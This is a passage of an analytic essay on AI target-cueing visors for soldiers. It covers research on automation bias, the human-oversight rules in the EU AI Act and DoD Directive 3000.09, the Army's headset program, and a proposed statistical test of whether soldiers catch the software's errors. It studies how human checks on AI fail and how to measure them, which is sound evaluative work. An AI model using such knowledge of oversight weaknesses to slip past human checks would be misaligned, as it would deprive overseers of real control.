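With a failure rate of 1%, a soldier has only a 39% chance of seeing a failure in 50 practice trials, and would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance. An instructor who wants soldiers to experience failures therefore has to add them.

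Several of these experiments included such practice, but none tested whether it made people better at catching errors, because everyone within each experiment received the same practice. Monfort and colleagues had everyone practise with both perfect software and software that was only 25% reliable. They cite earlier research in which trust fell sharply after the first major failure, and they wanted that fall to happen before the experiment began. Soldiers in both of Graybeal's experiments practised with the largest cue error.

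The type of failure probably matters. People searched longer when marks were missing and gave up sooner when marks were false, so an instructor who wants soldiers to search unmarked areas should include unmarked threats, not just false marks. But soldiers who practise with far more failures than they will meet in the field might neglect a good cue.

A direct test would give two groups equal practice, one with perfect cues and the other with some threats left unmarked. Both would then use the same cues to search for marked and unmarked threats, while a third group would search without cues. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether the habit lasts once the software is nearly always right again.

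### Looking before the marks appear

Of these measures, delaying the marks has the best evidence for protecting detection of uncued targets. It worked in Drew and colleagues' version, where people clicked to see the software's assessment, and in Kunar's, where the marks appeared after a first search. But the participants in both studies were untrained and searched still images. Kunar's result also combines marked and unmarked cancers, so the evidence specific to uncued targets comes mainly from Drew and colleagues' 31 participants.

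If people have to click to see an assessment, the software can't draw their attention to a place they never thought to check, which is much of the reason for having a cue. Marks that appear automatically after the first search can do this, but people may do that first search less thoroughly, as Du-Crow and colleagues found.

Clicking to see a cue need not add much time. Readers of mammograms who could click on a place to see the software's rating detected masses better than they did unaided (*p* = .012), and took 85.9 seconds per case instead of 84.7. But that comparison is with unaided reading, and a soldier's alternative would be a box that appears immediately. At a third of a second per object, the rate estimated for Warden and colleagues' toy blocks, looking at 12 figures would take four seconds, so a soldier could look at six of them during a two-second delay. The delay would also give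 an armed man whom the software had already detected two more seconds to fire.

No comparable evidence supports soft highlights, graded marks, accurate placement or paired cues. They have improved search overall or search for marked targets, but the experiments do not show that they restore detection of unmarked ones. Less reliable cues did help soldiers find unexpected targets in Yeh and Wickens's experiment, which suggests that people can recover some of the attention that a cue takes, but no army would make its software worse for that purpose. Delaying the cue might have a similar effect with a smaller drawback when there is time, as when a soldier is watching a street from a rooftop or studying a drone's photographs. For a soldier turning a corner, any delay long enough to allow a useful first look may be too long to be safe.

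## Judging the claim that a human in the loop provides meaningful oversight

Even well-designed cues will miss some threats and flag some harmless people. Armies, companies and lawmakers usually answer that a person makes the final decision, but they rarely say how many of the software's errors that person has to catch.

### What the rules ask of the person

The European Union's AI Act sets out the duty in most detail. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and interpret and override its output. Companies must also enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

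The article's awareness requirement is modest. A company might argue that warning users that the cues might be unreliable satisfies it, although the general requirement for effective oversight would still apply. In the toy-block experiment, such a warning did not stop students from following most of the wrong arrows. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

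Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If each reviewer catches half of the wrong matches, two reviewers will catch three-quarters of them if their errors are independent, but only half if both miss the same ones. The rule applies only after the system reports a match, so it doesn't cover people the system failed to identify.

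None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date probably applies to software that marks medical images. The Act excludes systems made only for military use, so it will not cover a soldier's visor.

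The main policy for American weapons with autonomous functions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

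Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's earlier *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which concerned the directive's 2012 version, corrected a similar mistake by an Army colonel.

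The directive puts cueing software in its less strict category, semi-autonomous weapons. These may find, track and identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target or specific group of targets. They are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, in which three top officials verify before fielding that the controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. The exemption makes sense only if the operator really selects the target, and the experiments with wrong cues give reason to doubt that operators always do.

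The armed services must still test semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions and certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. The Department of Defense also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. But its stated goal in minimising failures is to reduce attacks on unintended targets, which does not cover cases where both the software and the soldier overlook a gunman.

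The directive also may not cover a visor, because it applies only to weapon systems. Cueing software in a rifle sight probably counts as part of a weapon, but the same software in a headset that only displays information may not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force. Even that definition would probably exclude a visor whose wearer chooses the target.

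The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise it within 90 days and then review it every year. The department does not seem to have published a new version by early December. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", again without specifying what that means. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and ran the aircraft-recognition experiment with Kahn, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

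International rules are further off. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The experts will have to settle what the rules cover, because international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If the rules cover only weapons that can attack without an operator's approval, they will not apply to a visor that marks people for a soldier to shoot.

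### What soldiers will decide with the new headsets

The US Army is developing its headsets through the Soldier Borne Mission Command program. In September 2025, Anduril announced a $159 million agreement and Rivet a $195 million one to build prototypes with augmented reality, night vision and AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Anduril has since built hundreds of first-phase systems, and the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment has tested some of them.

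DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that Anduril then changed the design, making the horizontal field of view almost 70% wider. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the company plans to provide hundreds of these prototypes for tests beginning in early 2027, and that the Army could narrow its choice of supplier in 2028. That leaves time to test how well soldiers catch the software's errors before the Army commits to a design.

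The wider view might help soldiers catch errors, since the narrow view in Warden's headset experiment probably made wrong cues more harmful. But a wider display also has room for more clutter.

The two companies seem to plan different roles for the soldier. Anduril's EagleEye is meant to combine mission planning, enhanced vision and control of robots or weapons fire in one set of equipment, according to Army Recognition. A headset that can direct weapons fire is easier to classify as part of a weapon system, so it would be harder to argue that the directive's testing rules don't apply to it.

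Terrill reports that Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, wants soldiers to command AI agents that command robots and drones. That could move the soldier's decision much further from the target, because the soldier might never see the people the drones find, while a soldier who accepts a box on a visor can at least look at the man inside it. If the agent needed the soldier's approval for each target, the soldier would face the same problem as the wearer of a cueing visor, probably with worse evidence. If the agent didn't need approval, the soldier would be supervising an autonomous weapon, and the Army would normally need the senior review.

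### The case against relying on an overseer

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies also cause harm, because agencies can adopt faulty software on the grounds that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

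Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the decision. For a soldier's visor, this would mean testing soldiers with the actual software, because results from students searching for toy blocks could not show that soldiers would catch the software's errors.

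Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita reach a milder conclusion in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, and that automation bias depends on the organisation and the technical design as well as the user. They compare the Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS, which performs similar tasks under different doctrine and training. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. If the organisation is part of the cause, warning individual soldiers about automation bias will solve only part of the problem.

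Speed also makes checking harder. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may produce military targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US operation against Iran. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

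Early in the same war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Someone who checked the target against only those data would have approved it. The case did not involve an overlay, but it shows that even a careful overseer needs information from another source.

### Why keep a person anyway

One reply is that people often do better with software than without it. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, radiologists with AI found more cancers without causing more false alarms. An army that rejected a visor because it made soldiers less vigilant might therefore lose more lives than it saved.

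Software can also monitor a person for mistakes. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) asked 25 military students to protect a simulated convoy using three drones while an eye tracker monitored where they looked. If a student had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display highlighted it. Each student completed one mission with this help and one without, and students performed significantly better with it.

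This arrangement gives people time to look before any cue appears, much like the delayed marks on mammograms. It also seems unobtrusive, since 88% of the students did not notice the cues. But the simulation created the events, so the software could not miss any. The result therefore supports using software to catch what people overlook, but it provides no evidence about whether people would notice an event that the software had missed.

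The other main reply is that oversight involves more than finding targets. Ramos (2026), who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues this from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In a 2009 firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources, but he argues that software should inform such a decision and never make it.

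Ramos's reason is that fighting on the ground requires people to interpret what they see. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers judge which it is from behaviour and context in a way that software cannot. His own case also shows how human judgment can fail without any AI when several apparently separate reports agree.

Even if Ramos is right about interpretation, cues could weaken it. A soldier can judge the intentions only of people they notice, and the marks could lead them to overlook the man in the doorway. A soldier who sees the red box before the child inside it may also interpret the child's crouch differently. Human judgment is therefore a good reason to keep a person in the decision, but it isn't evidence that a person wearing a cueing visor will exercise that judgment.

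### Ten missed threats in a hundred

Critics and defenders disagree partly because they compare different things. Suppose that 100 armed people pass a checkpoint, the software marks 90 of them, and a soldier accepts every correct mark. Suppose also that the soldier's chance of catching an unmarked threat is either 72% or 53%, the detection rates for the nuclear device near an uncued soldier and near a cued tank, respectively. Without the software, the soldier would find 72% of all the threats.

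| | Threats missed out of 100 | Caught out of the 10 that the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 28 | 7.2 |
| Software alone | 10 | 0 |
| Both, with the soldier as watchful as before | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Both, with the soldier less watchful | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Even the less watchful soldier misses far fewer threats with the software than without it, and the two together miss fewer than the software alone. Defenders of the visor are right to cite both facts. Critics are also right that the cues have weakened the check that was supposed to make the software safe, since the soldier now catches only 5.3 of the software's ten misses instead of 7.2.

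The first comparison is hard to reverse. If the soldier catches 53% of the threats the software misses, the software would have to miss about 60 of the 100 threats before the two together did worse than the soldier alone. The size of the second effect is much less certain. If the soldier's catch rate fell by 4.5 points, Warden's pooled estimate, rather than to 53%, the soldier would let through about 3.3 threats instead of 2.8.

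The example also assumes that the software's misses are no harder to see than other threats. But a man in deep shadow may be hard for both the software and the soldier to see. If the soldier would find only three of those ten people without cues, the soldier will miss seven even if the cues have no effect on vigilance. A low catch rate therefore suggests weak oversight but doesn't prove that the cues caused it.

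Soldiers may also reject some correct marks, as the airport screeners did. Let *m* be the number of threats that the software misses, *q* the share of those that the soldier catches, and *a* the share of correct marks that the soldier accepts. The number missed out of 100 is

*m*(1 − *q*) + (100 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

If the less watchful soldier accepts only 95% of the software's correct marks, the number of missed threats rises from 4.7 to 9.2. If the soldier accepts less than about 94%, the soldier and the software together miss more threats than the software would alone.

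The largest omission is people who are not threats. Suppose that 1,000 unarmed people also pass the checkpoint, and that a soldier without the software mistakes 20 of them for threats. The software wrongly marks 50. Suppose also that a soldier using it accepts 40% of those marks, the rate Warden reports from Yeh and Wickens's experiment, and mistakes 1% of the other 950 people for threats. That soldier mistakes 20 + 9.5, or about 30, unarmed people for threats. In this invented case, the visor cuts missed threats from 28 to 4.7 but puts about ten more innocent people in danger. Whether the team is better than the soldier alone depends on how the army weighs the two kinds of error.

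### A test an army could run before buying

An army could settle much of this question by testing soldiers with the actual visor and software before buying them. The test would include threats the software fails to mark and harmless people it wrongly marks as threats, and evaluators would record how often soldiers catch each kind of error. A second group would judge the same scenes wearing the visor with the cues turned off, and a third would judge them without the visor, to separate the effect of the cues from that of the display.

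The errors should come from the software itself. An evaluator could run it on recordings of staged exercises, find the armed people it missed, and build the test around those scenes. Deleting marks at random from scenes that the software handled correctly would take less work but would probably make the test too easy.

The errors and the armed people should also be as rare in the test as in the field, or soldiers will check more carefully than they would on patrol. Soldiers should have only as much time as they would on a street. They should also have used the visor for several weeks beforehand, so that the test measures habits instead of first impressions.

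Missed threats are rare under these conditions. If one person in 100 is armed and the software misses one armed person in ten, one person in 1,000 is an unmarked threat. A soldier who spends three seconds on each person will see 2,000 people in 100 minutes and meet about two unmarked threats. False marks are much easier to collect, because software that marks one unarmed person in ten would produce about 198 in the same session.

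A test with few unmarked threats gives only a rough estimate of how often soldiers catch them. The table shows the 95% range for the true catch rate when soldiers catch 70% of the unmarked threats in the test.

| Unmarked threats in the test | Caught | Range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 35 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

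A test with ten unmarked threats can't reliably distinguish the two soldiers in the checkpoint example. Suppose the pass mark is 63%, about halfway between their catch rates, so a soldier must catch at least seven of the ten to pass. A soldier whose true catch rate is 72% would fail 30% of the time, and one whose true rate is 53% would pass 23% of the time. With 100 unmarked threats and the same pass mark, each mistake would happen at most about 3% of the time.

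The calculations treat every threat as a separate piece of evidence, but one soldier's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between one soldier's answers is 0.1, then 100 threats divided among ten soldiers provide about as much information as

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53,

independent ones. Dividing them among 50 soldiers, with two each, provides the equivalent of about 91. The long sessions that realistic rarity demands therefore have one advantage, since they force the evaluator to recruit many soldiers.

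A comparison with soldiers who have no cues needs even more data. Suppose the Army will accept a drop of at most 10 percentage points in the catch rate, and the true rate is 72% with or without cues. An evaluator then needs about 250 of these threats in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop at the usual 5% level. At two threats per soldier, that means about 125 soldiers with cues and 125 without, each tested for a little under two hours. The experiment would be large by the standards of research on cues, but it would cost little compared with the $354 million the Army has committed to prototypes.

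### Setting the pass mark

The army should choose its pass mark before it sees the results. The directive's word "appropriate" fits almost any catch rate, and officials who have worked for years on a visor will be tempted to call whatever rate it achieved appropriate.

A safe rule would require the bottom of the 95% range to be above the minimum acceptable rate. If the minimum is 60%, soldiers would have to catch at least 70 of 100 unmarked threats. In a test with only ten, they would have to catch all ten, because catching nine would give a range that starts near 55%. This rule gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test, since a small test is more likely to pass by luck when only the observed rate counts.

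The catch rate also needs its own pass mark, separate from the total number of missed threats. Suppose the army allows the soldier and software together to miss four threats in 100. If the software alone misses ten, the soldier must catch at least six of them. If an improved version misses five, the soldier must catch only one, and if it misses four, a soldier who approves every output without looking will pass. An army may decide that such software no longer needs a human check on its misses, but it should then say so instead of calling the soldier's role oversight.

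Soldiers could also catch every threat the AI missed by calling everyone armed, and catch every false mark by rejecting all marks. To keep them from passing a test this way, the army needs to limit how many unarmed people they can misidentify as armed and how many correct marks they can reject. It should publish the results for marked and unmarked people separately, since the average could be good even if the result for one group is poor.

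One successful test would not be enough, because a software update can change which people the system misses, and an enemy who learns its weaknesses can exploit them. The Department of Defense already requires monitoring to identify when changes to a system or its surroundings call for more testing. That rule could naturally extend to repeating the soldiers' part of the test as well as the software's.

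### Duties that a catch rate leaves out

A soldier can correctly identify a man as armed and still have no right to shoot him. The man may be a police officer, a shopkeeper guarding a shop or a fighter trying to surrender. An evaluator could measure part of the judgment that Ramos describes by staging some of these situations and checking whether soldiers recognise them. But there are too many possible situations to cover, and military lawyers would disagree about the right answer in some.

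Long before a soldier sees a box, commanders also decide where to use the visor, whom the software should look for, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. If they send soldiers into a crowded market with software trained on open desert, the soldiers may pass every test and still be unable to prevent most of the harm.

Test scores also cannot settle who is responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own. But a soldier who had two seconds to decide, and whose visor had never been wrong in training, has a weaker claim to have decided freely. Test results could show whether the army gave the soldier a realistic chance of catching the error, but the army would still have to decide how to divide the blame between the soldier,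 the commander who issued the visor and the company that built it.

Evaluators can only partly test the power to stop. They can check that soldiers know how to turn the cues off and that the control works, as Article 14 will require for civilian systems. It is much harder to test whether soldiers would use the control when their commander is in a hurry and the rest of the squad trusts the cues. Field records would be better evidence, especially of how often soldiers rejected a cue or turned the cues off, and what happened to those soldiers afterwards.
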